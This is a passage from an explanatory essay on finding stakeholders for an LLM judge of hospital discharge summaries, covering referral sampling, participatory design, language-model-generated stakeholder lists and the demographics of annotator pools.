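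Recall doesn't measure how many surplus names a search produces. Referral produced 127 names and the reconstructed list had 85, so at least 42 of the referred names, or a third, were not on that list. This is tolerable in a first search because a team can quickly remove irrelevant names but can't consult people it has never heard of.

Lim also tried starting from a ready-made list. She gave people 50 names, some from the project documents and others of UCL staff added as decoys, and asked them to mark the stakeholders, score their influence from 1 to 10 and add anyone missing. This produced 76 names and only 39 roles. A ready-made list may discourage people from thinking beyond it, which would matter to a team that starts from a list written by a language model. The comparison is loose, though, because the open search grew over four rounds.

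The rankings were reasonable but less impressive. One measure was PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, which gives a person a high score when other high-scoring people recommend them. Its ranking of roles correlated with the reconstructed ranking at 0.60 for the open search and 0.71 for the ready-made list, with a margin of about 0.2 either way. The calculation covered only roles that were on both lists, so it can't show whether a search missed anyone. Shape of Code also points out that there is no way of knowing whether the project would have done just as well with a different order of priorities.

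### What hindsight and a single site do to the result

Lim collected her data after the system had been running for two years, when the staff had already seen who complained, who had to fix things and whose absence had caused trouble. The overlooked role is the most persuasive result for the method and also the one hindsight affects most. People could name the role in 2009, but they might not have named it before the project started, when the information would have been useful.

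Hindsight may also have made recall look better than it was. The reconstructed list and the referrals both came from documents and people involved in the project. A group that neither source mentioned, such as visitors who used the library once a year, would be missing from both lists and so wouldn't lower recall. Shape of Code mentions "criminal" as a role with an interest in an access system, because a criminal cares how easily the system can be beaten. Colleagues are unlikely to recommend a criminal for interview, so a team needs something like Alexander's slot for hostile agents to think of the role.

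A university is also a favourable place to try referral. Its staff work for one employer and can look each other up, and most will answer a colleague's email. By contrast, a discharge summary passes from a hospital to a family practice, a pharmacy and the patient's home, and the people who handle it may never have met. Because the evidence comes from only one site, nobody can say how much worse referral would work among them. *StakeSource2.0* (Lim, Damian and Finkelstein, 2011) later introduced a web tool for collecting recommendations, which makes the method easier to use on large projects but doesn't give people contacts they lack.

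Even with these doubts, the UCL figures are a good reason to ask for referrals. Asking takes a short conversation with each person, and the number of roles grew from 28 to 70, enough to make the exercise worthwhile even if hindsight accounts for a fair amount of the increase.

### Two rounds of referral for the discharge summaries

Suppose the hospital asks a hospital doctor, a family doctor and a patient who else uses these summaries, shapes them or is affected by them. It asks them to name roles and give a reason for each, then asks someone in each new role the same question. The answers below are invented, but each describes an ordinary part of a patient's return home.

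| Round | Person asked | New role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital doctor | Ward nurse | Goes through the summary with the patient before they leave |
| 1 | Family doctor | Community pharmacist | Has to work out which of the old drugs the patient should stop |
| 1 | Patient | Family carer | Sorts the tablets and makes the follow-up appointments |
| 2 | Ward nurse | Relatives named in the record | The summary may mention a brother's mental illness or a son's drinking |
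| 2 | Community pharmacist | Care home nurse | Gives residents their medicines from the list in the summary |
| 2 | Family carer | Interpreter | Has to put the summary into the patient's language, often by phone |

The list has grown from three roles to nine, and several of the new ones would judge a draft by something the original three might not mention. The pharmacist wants the draft to say explicitly that a drug has been stopped, because a drug missing from the list could have been left out by mistake. The interpreter would object to abbreviations and to phrases such as "query cardiac cause", which are hard to follow even in English. The carer may want to know who to ring on a Sunday night.

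The relatives' interests conflict with those of the doctors. A family doctor may value a full family history, and a rubric that rewards thoroughness will favour a draft that includes it. The brother may think his illness doesn't belong in a document about someone else's hip. He doesn't use the summary, has no part in producing it and probably doesn't know he is in it, so he meets only one of Glinz and Wieringa's conditions, which is that the system affects him negatively. The hospital can't phone him for his opinion, because the call would reveal that the patient had been admitted. It would have to ask people in general how they would feel about appearing in a relative's record.

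The table also shows how much the results depend on who the hospital asks first. The interpreter is in the table because of the carer, who is there because of the patient. If the hospital had started with only the two doctors, these answers would not have led it to the carer or the interpreter within two rounds. Nor would starting with an articulate, English-speaking patient who lives alone. The hospital should therefore start with several patients in different circumstances, including some who were discharged to a care home and some who needed an interpreter in hospital.

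After two rounds, the hospital should compare its list with the rings. It will see that referral has produced nobody who regulates, bought or maintains the software, probably because the people it asked were thinking about patients. It can find those people in its own records. It could also follow a few summaries from the ward to the patient's home and note everyone who reads or acts on them. Alexander observes that people always modify written procedures in practice, so a receptionist who decides which summaries the family doctor sees today may not appear in any procedure.

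The hospital should keep asking until the answers include no new relevant roles. New ones were still appearing in the second round, so it would be too early to stop.

### What participatory design adds

So far the hospital has defined the problem, asked the questions and decided whose answers to pursue. Participatory design gives some of that work to the people affected. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions feared that employers would use computers to deskill jobs and tighten control over staff. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members studied the systems employers were planning and drew up their own demands. Later agreements between unions and employers let workers elect stewards to represent them on new technology. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Nordic graphic workers and researchers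 together designed tools for laying out newspaper pages, trying out ideas on mock-ups before anyone built the tools.

Besides a good list of who is affected, this tradition calls for those people to help decide what the problem is and to choose who speaks for them.

An episode that Alexander quotes from Enid Mumford, a British researcher with similar aims, shows the value of the first principle. Mumford suggested that a group of clerks think about how to solve their office's problems, then forgot she had done so. Her technical design group produced a system it thought was excellent and presented it to the clerks, who received it in silence. One of the senior clerks then stood up and presented a plan that solved most of the office's problems with efficiency and job satisfaction. The designers had known from the start that the clerks were stakeholders, but had treated them as people to survey.

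If patients and carers at the hospital were free to define the problem, they might say that the summary's wording matters less than the fact that it arrives four days after they get home. An LLM judge that scores the text would never detect the delay, however many roles it represented. Patients and carers might also want the hospital to write two documents, one for the family doctor and one for them, and the judge would then need two standards.

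Letting patients choose their own representative also guards against selection by managers, who have reason to pick somebody articulate, available and broadly satisfied. According to Alexander, when one person speaks for another, "patients want this" becomes "this person believes that patients want this", which a court would treat as hearsay. An elected representative still reports a belief about what patients want, but has a reason to ask them, and they can replace a representative who doesn't.

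The idea is hard to transfer from a factory to a hospital. Scandinavian metalworkers had a union with members, meetings and elections, while recently discharged patients have no such organisation and mostly don't know each other. Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *REConnect*, that standard participatory methods suit organisations and take too little account of trust, power and culture in communities outside them. Their approach comes from 26 software projects in Nepal and Canada, including a service that helps women facing homelessness to find shelter. They stress building trust before asking for requirements, and finding the informal figures a community listens to. Four representatives of partner communities confirmed that the resulting principles matched their experience. The projects all belonged to a programme at the University of Victoria, where most of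 the researchers work, and had no comparison group, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than that this solution works.

A hospital could start by asking existing bodies, such as a carers' association and a kidney patients' group, to choose representatives by their own procedures. It would have to find another way to reach patients who belong to no group. It should involve the representatives before it writes the judge's rubric, because once the rubric is written, the hospital will already have decided what counts as a fault.

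### When the stakeholders don't know the answer

A team can have a good list of stakeholders and still lack the information it needs. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work with a multinational energy company that wanted to replace its ageing software for checking emissions data. The researchers used action research, which means they helped to solve the company's problem and studied what happened. The company needed to know what the new system should do and how much of that the old one already did.

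The researchers identified stakeholders partly by following Pacheco and Garcia's recommendations. They began with the structure of the team responsible for the data and sorted candidates into beneficiaries, technical staff and managers. After discussion with the team's management, they added people from elsewhere, including the manager of the old system and a representative of its developers. The final list had 14 stakeholders. The researchers interviewed them, brought them all together for a workshop to agree on the main themes, and turned the results into 105 requirements.

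In a questionnaire, stakeholders then said whether they understood each requirement, whether it met a need and whether the old software already covered it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Agreement was 0.94 on whether the requirements were understandable, 0.90 on whether they met a need and 0.45 on whether the old software already covered them. On that last question, stakeholders were not unanimous about any requirement, and a majority agreed on only half of them.

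The list left out government bodies, which also receive the company's reports, and external auditors, whom the reports have to satisfy. But an auditor probably would not have known what the old software could do, so adding one would not have raised the 0.45 by much. That knowledge had been scattered or lost over the years, and asking more people for their impressions could not restore it. Karper and colleagues recommend checking what stakeholders say against reports, logs, documentation and the software itself. The participants also thought it had been a mistake to ask what people wanted before establishing what they had.

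Some people on the list still went unheard. When the researchers asked for priorities, the Swedish users sent no ratings and one of the three managers did not reply. The researchers had told them that they would take silence to mean that their colleagues' answers represented them well enough. The German users were better represented, even with a single participant, because he collected his colleagues' views before he answered.

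This evidence comes from one company with one old system, and stakeholders' knowledge may be more accurate elsewhere. Still, the hospital's situation is similar, because it is adding a judge to a discharge process that has been running for decades. If it asks people in its nine roles whether summaries currently explain why a drug was stopped, the ward nurse may say they usually do and the pharmacist may say they hardly ever do, each answering honestly from the summaries they remember. The hospital should let the people in these roles decide whether the explanation matters, then count how many of 100 recent summaries contain it.

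## Using a language model to draw up the list

The hospital needed two rounds of conversations to get from three roles to nine. A language model can suggest a dozen in seconds, and some research teams now use one to choose the roles an evaluator will represent. They either give the model documents to search or simply ask it who has a stake.

### Extracting roles from research papers

In *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe MAJ-Eval, a method that builds a panel of LLM judges from published research. They argue that results from earlier panels were hard to reproduce because researchers made up the judges' roles by hand. One team's "teacher" might check grammar while another team's assessed pupil engagement.

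With MAJ-Eval, a researcher first chooses papers about the task, preferably ones based on interviews. A language model records every stakeholder it finds in each paper, with a description, their concerns and the evidence for each concern. It then merges similar stakeholders into groups and removes duplicate concerns. For example, it groups education technology developers, who emphasise usability, with AI developers, who emphasise robustness, as system developers.

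For each remaining concern, the model writes a character with a name, a background, a specialty, a temperament and social ties. One is Emily Thompson, a curious four-year-old from Seattle. Each character scores an output alone, discusses it with the others in its group and may then change its score. Finally, the system averages the scores and summarises the comments.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of outputs that experts had already rated. The first was 70 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written for parents to use when reading stories to children aged three to six. The second was 102 summaries of medical research. The role lists for the story questions came from three papers, and those for the medical summaries came from two. The researchers chose all five papers based on recency, relevance and available resources.

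The panel's overall quality scores for the story questions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the experts' ratings when the panel used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.43 when it used Qwen3-235B. The best other automatic method reached 0.36. For the medical summaries, the panel reached 0.39 with either model, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative. Discussion brought 15 of the 20 groups closer to the experts.

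The panel did worse on grammar, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.18 for the story questions. ROUGE-L, an old formula that measures how much wording a text shares with a reference version, had a correlation of 0.32. The researchers suggest that the characters prioritized educational value over correct grammar.

These correlations are moderate and come from small samples, but they show that detailed characters can help. When the researchers replaced the characters with one-line role descriptions, the correlation for the medical summaries fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with Qwen and from 0.40 to 0.30 with Claude. The difference for the story questions was much smaller.

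### What agreement with experts can't show

The experts rated each story question and its answer on four qualities that researchers had set in advance: grammar, whether the answer fitted the question, whether the pair connected the story to real-world knowledge, and whether it suited young children. The test didn't compare the panel's ratings with those of parents or children. A high correlation therefore shows that the panel predicts these experts' ratings of these qualities, but doesn't show that it represents parents.

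With Claude, the simulated parents and the simulated children each had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' overall ratings, and the simulated AI developers had 0.42. If simulated four-year-olds and simulated software developers match the experts about equally well, the correlation doesn't show whether either group represents anyone. Real parents might even have a lower correlation, because any concern of theirs that the experts ignored would pull their scores away from the experts'. Similarly, the simulated language researchers moved further from the experts after their discussion turned to matters such as vocabulary richness.

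The medical lists give another reason for doubt. Given the same two papers, Qwen listed four groups: clinicians, clinical librarians, medical researchers and researchers who synthesise evidence. Claude listed six, including "public health consumers", the only group on either list from outside the professions. The two panels had almost identical correlations with the experts, so a hospital that used this measure to choose between the lists would have no reason to prefer the one that included the public.

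Neither list had a group called patients. One of the two papers was about clinicians' trust in AI advice and the other about using language models for systematic reviews, so patients were unlikely to appear. A hospital that wants to extract roles from documents should choose documents based on whose experience they record. Interviews with carers, complaints from patients and incident reports from pharmacies would be a better start than a search for papers on discharge summaries.

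The requirement to record evidence is the most useful part of MAJ-Eval for this purpose, because a person can check that evidence. For example, Qwen listed as one of parents' concerns that questions should stay close to the story but introduce knowledge of the wider world. The evidence it recorded was that the evaluation task defines this expectation. The researchers' own instructions had said that parents wanted this, and Qwen presented the instruction as a finding about parents. The concern also closely matches one of the four qualities that the experts rated, so it may have raised the correlation.

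### Asking for the top three

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, did without documents. They gave GPT-4o a definition of a stakeholder and a one-line description of an AI system, and asked for the top three users, the top three subjects of the system's decisions and the top three people with a secondary stake. For an AI assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery, the resulting list was:

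- surgeons, primary care physicians and radiologists
- patients who need surgery, patients with chronic conditions and patients with acute injuries
- family members, nurses and healthcare administrators

This is a sensible list for one prompt. But the limit of three per category fixes its length and balance in advance, and the word "top" encourages the model to give obvious answers. If the hospital used this prompt for its discharge summaries, the family carer, interpreter, care home nurse and relatives named in the record might all fall into one category, which would have room for only three of them.

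The researchers then used the list to study disagreement about risk. They inserted each stakeholder into the description of the system, as in "surgeons using" the assistant, and had a model reword each description in six ways. A second tool predicted which risks from an IBM catalogue applied to each version. A risk counted for a stakeholder only if it appeared under every wording that produced any risks. The researchers called it a conflict when a risk counted for one stakeholder but not another.

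Conflicts arose over 66 per cent of the risks for a fraud detection system, 56 per cent for an autonomous vehicle and 21 per cent for the surgical assistant. These percentages measure how often a model's answers to different prompts disagreed, since no surgeon, patient or bank customer took part.

The measure also tends to rise with the number of roles, because a single dissenter is enough to make a conflict. Suppose the tool assigns a given risk to each role with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a conflict among n roles is then

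P(conflict) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10 per cent, a list of two roles contains a conflict 18 per cent of the time and a list of nine contains one 61 per cent of the time, although any given pair is equally likely to disagree in both lists. Adding a role can never remove an existing conflict. A team comparing lists of different lengths should measure the share of pairs that disagree, which in this example stays at 18 per cent however many roles there are.

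The strict rule for counting risks may explain part of the differences between the three systems. A risk that appeared under some wordings but not others counted as "not a risk", and if that happened for every stakeholder, the measure recorded agreement. The low rate for the surgical assistant could therefore reflect unstable predictions as well as shared views. The number of roles doesn't explain the differences, since one system had eight and the others nine.

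GPT-4o proposed nine stakeholders for the fraud detection system, but the researchers reported results for only eight because the risk tool predicted no risks for the ninth under any wording. Leaving it out affects the conflict rate, since a role with no risks would have conflicted with the others over any risk that all eight shared. It is also a poor way to treat a stakeholder, because an empty result may mean that people in the role face no risks or that the catalogue doesn't list the ones they face. An interpreter's objection to abbreviations, for instance, might not match any risk in a catalogue written for AI governance. If a tool returns nothing for a role, the hospital should talk to someone who holds it.

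Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that model-generated stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations, and they suggest adding feedback from real stakeholders.

### How much the list changes from run to run

Both of these studies used lists that nobody had checked for completeness. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) checked the completeness of lists from an early model, ChatGPT-3.5. They gave it NASA's brief for a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres and asked it to list the stakeholders, starting a new conversation each time. They compared 25 of its answers with a reference list of 12 stakeholders they had drawn up themselves.

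On average, ChatGPT found 6.76 of the 12, with a standard deviation of 1.56. It rarely named anyone plainly wrong, but each answer had about five entries that were too specific for this stage, such as a particular NASA laboratory. The results for the 12 reference stakeholders fell into a pattern:

| How often ChatGPT-3.5 named them | Stakeholders |
|---|---|
| Every time | NASA's administration; mission operations |
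| Commonly | Component manufacturers; partner agencies and governments; the public and academia |
| About half the time | The crew; regulators |
| Often missed | Launch operations; existing equipment and systems the mission could use; communications networks |
| Consistently missed | The US government, which pays for the mission |
| Never | The physical environment in which the mission operates |

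Whether some of these are really omissions depends on what counts as a stakeholder. Ofsa and Topcu had told the model that an environment or an engineered system could be a stakeholder, but under Alexander's rule the stakeholder would be the person responsible for the system. Leaving out the funder or the crew is harder to excuse. When ChatGPT missed the crew, it often named the committee that selects astronauts instead. A hospital should watch for the same substitution, because a list that includes the "patient experience team" can look as though it includes patients.

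ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its average of about seven is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. A newer model might well list the US government every time. Variation is a more lasting concern. In 2025, Claude and Qwen produced different role lists from the same papers. The test's design is also still useful. A hospital could run its chosen model 25 times and compare the answers with the nine roles it found by interview. This would take little effort, and the hospital would learn more from it than from results based on an old model and a space mission.

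Variation between runs is easy to handle by repeating the question. If the answers are independent and a model names a role in half of them, the role has a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five runs. For a role named in one answer out of ten, the chance is 65 per cent in ten runs and 93 per cent in 25. But repeating the question won't reveal a role the model never names, such as the physical environment in the Ceres test. To find such roles, the hospital has to change the question, the model or the source.

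### Using a model to prompt people

People can use a model's list to remind themselves of someone they had forgotten, instead of accepting it as finished. The evidence for this use is better.

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who create AI applications by writing prompts. Ten such people helped design it. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about possible harms while writing prompts. Farsight uses a language model to suggest how people might use an application, who has a stake in each use, and how each stakeholder might be harmed. The suggestions form a tree that the user can edit and extend.

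The researchers tested Farsight with 42 people at Google. Each participant first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined another application using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide, with 14 people assigned to each. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, while the guide made almost no difference.

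The full version had the strongest effect on whether people considered indirect stakeholders, such as someone mentioned in a text that the AI summarises. The brother whose illness appears in a patient's discharge summary is one example. The simpler version showed only one direct stakeholder for each use, and Wang and colleagues think that seeing unexpected people in the full tree taught users to look for them. The effect appeared when participants were working without the tool, so they had apparently picked up a habit and weren't just copying suggestions.

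The final task came in the same session, so how long the habit lasts is unknown. It is also unclear whether the extra harms mattered. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom also wrote the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity. They agreed very little, with kappas of 0.14 and 0.09, and people whom the applications might affect took no part.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried a similar idea during a live discussion. Their tool transcribes what people say and sends the transcript to GPT-4o, which describes three stakeholders missing from the room. Users can then read what each character disagrees with, what it thinks the group has overlooked, and a question it might ask. Fulay and Roy used the tool at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability, where all 19 participants were students and most were already committed to the cause.

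The students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts before they saw any characters. The characters the tool then generated were often local business owners and university maintenance staff. One student remarked that maintenance workers know more about where waste occurs than the university's president. Two groups added questions about the cost of green policies to small businesses, closely following the tool's suggestions. The students rejected most of its other questions because they found some too general and already had others on their lists.

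The results were good partly because the prompt told GPT-4o that the people in the room were undergraduates, asked for stakeholders who were not undergraduates, and required at least one with little interest in sustainability. A hospital could likewise tell a model who is on its committee and ask it to suggest who is missing, including someone who would rather the project didn't go ahead.

The study had no comparison group, so role-play without AI might have worked as well. Fulay and Roy also did not ask any business owners or maintenance staff whether the characters represented them. One student worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That is a serious risk for a hospital, because consulting simulated patients is free, possible at any time and unlikely to lead to a formal complaint.

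The most elaborate version of this approach applies snowball sampling to simulated people. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) start with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model answers as each role in turn and names others who influence the AI system or are affected by it. Software merges roles with similar descriptions, and the process repeats until no new roles appear or it reaches a set limit. The simulated stakeholders then pass ideas about risks to one another along the links these referrals created.

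Quercia also worked on StakeNet, the method that Lim tested at University College London, where a colleague could name someone from personal experience. But in the simulation, every answer comes from the same model, so changing the role only changes which part of the model's general knowledge the prompt brings out. Answers given in the role of a ward nurse would therefore miss local details, such as the fact that one family practice still receives its summaries by fax.

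Zhou and colleagues compared the output of their method and two simpler AI methods with 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in workshops. Only 108 of these risks (44 per cent) matched one from any of the three methods. The comparison concerns risks, not roles, but it is a reason not to rely on simulated stakeholders alone.

The simulation was more useful as a starting point for people. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, received a list of risks and worked out what might follow from those risks. The six teams given the simulation's list averaged 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the five teams given a list of the same length from the practitioners. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the whole difference came from later consequences. Eleven teams are too few for a precise estimate, and a count doesn't show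 whether the additional risks were important. Still, the result fits Farsight's, and in both cases the gain came from what people did after seeing the model's suggestions.

The researchers suggest that organisations use the tool's output to decide whom to recruit. If a simulated mental health advocate raises several serious risks, for example, an organisation has a reason to pay for a real one to attend. The researchers say organisations shouldn't use the output to replace real participants or submit it to auditors and regulators as evidence from stakeholders.

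### A procedure for the hospital

The people who will review the model's suggestions should first write down their own, as the students did before they saw the characters. This takes little effort and helps prevent a ready-made list from narrowing their ideas, as may have happened at University College London.

The hospital should then put several different questions to the model, because rewording one question is unlikely to uncover roles that its basic approach misses. It could ask:

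- What do people use a discharge summary for after the patient goes home, and who takes part in each use?
- Who could fill each slot in Alexander's rings?
- Who pays for the drafting software, approves it or regulates it?
- Who might the summary harm without ever seeing it?
- If you were a community pharmacist, who else would you say has a stake? (The hospital should repeat this for every role it already has.)

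Suppose the hospital asks each question five times, in a new conversation each time, and does the same with a second model from another developer. This gives 50 lists if we count the referral question once. If each list has a dozen roles, the hospital will have 600 entries, most of them duplicates. Software can group the duplicates, but a person should check the groups, since a program may put "family carer", "care home nurse" and "relative named in the record" together even though their interests are quite different. The hospital should keep the original wording under each group so that reviewers can undo a bad merge.

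It should also record how many lists name each role, without treating the number as a measure of importance. The figures in this table are invented.

| Candidate role | Lists that name it, out of 50 | What the reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 50 | Keep |
| Discharge quality committee | 22 | Remove, because the hospital has no such committee |
| Insurance assessor | 9 | Find out whether insurers receive the summaries |
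| Interpreter | 4 | Keep, and interview one |
| School nurse | 1 | Keep for the children's ward, because school nurses give pupils their medicines |

A rule that dropped every role named in fewer than five lists would have removed the interpreter and the school nurse but kept a committee that doesn't exist. The reviewers can use Glinz and Wieringa's seven conditions to settle doubtful cases. Some reviewers should be people who handle summaries outside the hospital, since the hospital's doctors may not know what a school nurse does with a summary.

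Reviewers can also make a list worse. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) gave GPT-4 a worked example of the stakeholders in a loan application and asked it to list those for disease diagnosis and for hiring. GPT-4 suggested many, but after a pilot study, and partly for practical reasons, the researchers kept four for each. The diagnosis list had patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and healthcare institutions, but no separate place for doctors or nurses. A short list made sense for the experiment, because each extra role would have given participants five more scenarios to judge. A hospital might face similar pressure to keep its list short. It should finish searching before it shortens the list, and record each role it removes and why.

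Most of the cost will be the reviewers' time. Chen and colleagues estimate that extracting roles from two papers and having four groups of judges debate one item cost about 42 cents, so the hospital can afford to rerun the model whenever the reviewers think of a better question.

Each role that survives the review is only a suggestion until someone who holds it confirms that they have a stake and explains it. The hospital should also ask these people for referrals, as it did in its first two rounds, and note any role they mention that appears in none of the 50 lists. For example, the lists could easily have missed the receptionist who currently decides which summaries the family doctor sees. If several such roles turn up, the hospital should put more effort into interviews, because further runs of the same questions will probably miss the same people.

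## Which groups are regularly left out, and why

Suppose the hospital draws 20 recent patients at random, and 5 per cent of its patients need an interpreter. The chance that the draw includes none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 100 patients, the chance falls below 1 per cent, so a larger draw will usually fix an omission that happens by chance. But if the hospital sends its invitations only in English, it will miss most of these patients however many letters it posts. This omission is systematic, meaning that it recurs across teams and methods, so repeating the same procedure does not fix it.

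Teams often respond to a gap by doing more of what they did before, such as asking more people or rerunning a language model. This works only for gaps that arise by chance, and language models have regular blind spots of their own, as the Ceres test showed. To repair a systematic omission, a team has to know what causes it.

### Commercial focus

Official guidance on AI recommends that developers involve many more people than they do. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) measured this difference in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, excluding guidance from private companies. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power towards the people AI systems affect. The same number wanted developers to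 understand the setting in which a system would operate, and 22 wanted them to anticipate risks better.

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system that the person had worked on. Typical end-users had taken part in 58 per cent of cases and experts in the field of application in 23 per cent. Only 5 per cent of respondents had used any method that involved the public. The most common reason for involving anyone was to understand stakeholders' needs (58 per cent), while 11 per cent wanted to give a say to the people the system affected.

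The survey's percentages imply that 42 of the 130 developers expected their system to affect people who didn't use it, and that six of those 42 involved any such people. Another 37 expected an effect on the general public, and three of them involved it. A better method of finding stakeholders would have helped these projects little, because the developers already knew whom they were leaving out. Kallina and colleagues found that developers who expected to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it, although the numbers are too small to rule out a modest difference.

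The people who decide whom to involve have other responsibilities. Respondents most often named the development team (44 per cent), senior executives (35 per cent) and the company's lawyers (35 per cent). Only 14 per cent named someone responsible for ethics. Eight of the ten interviewees said that stakeholders' input could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had reported significant risks to a vulnerable group and found management concerned only about bad press that might "affect our numbers".

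Outsiders who do take part tend to join late, mostly to test a prototype or its usability. None of the interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other people it would affect. At the hospital, a patient who first sees the drafting software at a usability test can object to a summary's layout, but it is too late to suggest that patients should have a separate document.

The survey has clear limits. Of its respondents, 82 per cent were men, 84 per cent lived in Europe, and most came through Prolific, a company that recruits research participants online. About two-thirds of the systems were for use inside an organisation, where leaving out the public may matter less. But the study probably attracted people already interested in involving stakeholders, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

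A public hospital's software supplier is trying to make a profit, even if the hospital may not be. Doctors who dislike the drafts can put the supplier's contract at risk, but carers can't. Appeals to conscience are unlikely to change this, but legal duties might, since respondents who said they involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked that among their most important reasons. Kallina and colleagues suggest making developers report, at the very start, how they agreed a system's objectives with the communities it will affect. The hospital could require the same report before approving the purchase.

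### Who fills annotator pools

AI companies used to publish more about their annotators than they do now. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The only detailed figures came from early work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 40 contractors who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT, about three-quarters were under 35, 90 per cent had a university education and just over half were in South-East Asia. Anthropic's annotators were all in the United States, 68 per cent were White, and more than 70 per cent had a university education. Chalkidis found no such figures for recent models, so outsiders can't tell whether the pools have become more varied. Researchers who publish academic datasets also often give one combined label for each item or leave out their annotators' characteristics, according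 to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026).

When research teams describe their annotators, the annotators are often young, educated speakers of English. Six university students, aged about 20 to 25, labelled prompts for the safety classifier in *Paved with True Intents* (2026). All 61 evaluators in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had a degree, and 59 per cent were British or American. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), all the annotators had English as their primary language and 86 per cent were born in the United States or Britain. About 89 per cent of the annotators for *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences in images, were aged 18 to 40. The paper presents their youth as an advantage, on the grounds that young people know current fashion trends. These four studies can't represent the whole field, but the first three all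 concern moral or social judgments, where a narrow pool of annotators is hard to defend.

In 2023, NLPositionality compared datasets and models with the judgments of volunteers from many countries and found the closest match with Western, White, younger and college-educated people. Two datasets from that period tried to correct this lean. DICES collected several people's safety ratings of each conversation so that disagreement stayed visible, and PRISM recruited 1,500 people, with demographically balanced samples from Britain and the United States.

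Meta has since made a larger attempt with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, against 1 per cent in PRISM. The researchers asked a recruitment company to match each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. When the first round missed the target, they paid for a second round aimed at the missing groups. The table gives the composition of the combined pool.

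| Country | Annotators | Aged 55 or over | No education beyond secondary school | Some or all of a graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 7.8% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| France | 505 | 7.7% | 6.5% | 50.1% |
| India | 1,192 | 4.2% | 14.9% | 29.3% |
| Italy | 531 | 8.9% | 15.8% | 44.6% |
| United States | 672 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 41.7% |

Ordinary administrative decisions explain much of this. People over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and needed live help by video call, which delayed their work or left it unfinished. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the recruitment company could check the quality of their work. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made it harder to recruit less educated people in countries where English is not the main language. Some groups also accepted invitations less often, so inviting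 the right mix of people was not enough; in India, 69 per cent of the final pool were men. The researchers later selected 2,215 annotators who were roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't also balance education.

They would have left people out even if they had hit their target. They were trying to match the users of generative AI, so their design excluded people who never use it, however much other people's use affects them.

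A person can be in the pool and still have no chance to express a preference, because none of the options reflects it. A religious annotator who has to choose among four secular messages of condolence will pick one, and the data won't show that they wanted something else. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The models' answers in English matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people on two broad dimensions of values. When a model produced four answers to the same everyday request, only 15 per cent of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60 per cent. The hospital could have a similar problem if every draft it shows to patients explains the prognosis in the same way.

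The survey results are also a reason not to rely on national quotas. Preferences on these everyday requests varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar across all five.

### What difference the pool makes

The missing older annotators matter because preferences between models can differ more by age than by politics or ethnicity. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two language models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

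A developer who asked only young Americans would therefore have chosen a different winner from one who asked only older Americans. Some of the change in rankings is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have asked for different things rather than judged the same answers differently. The researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that varied samples matter, but they have published their data for others to check.

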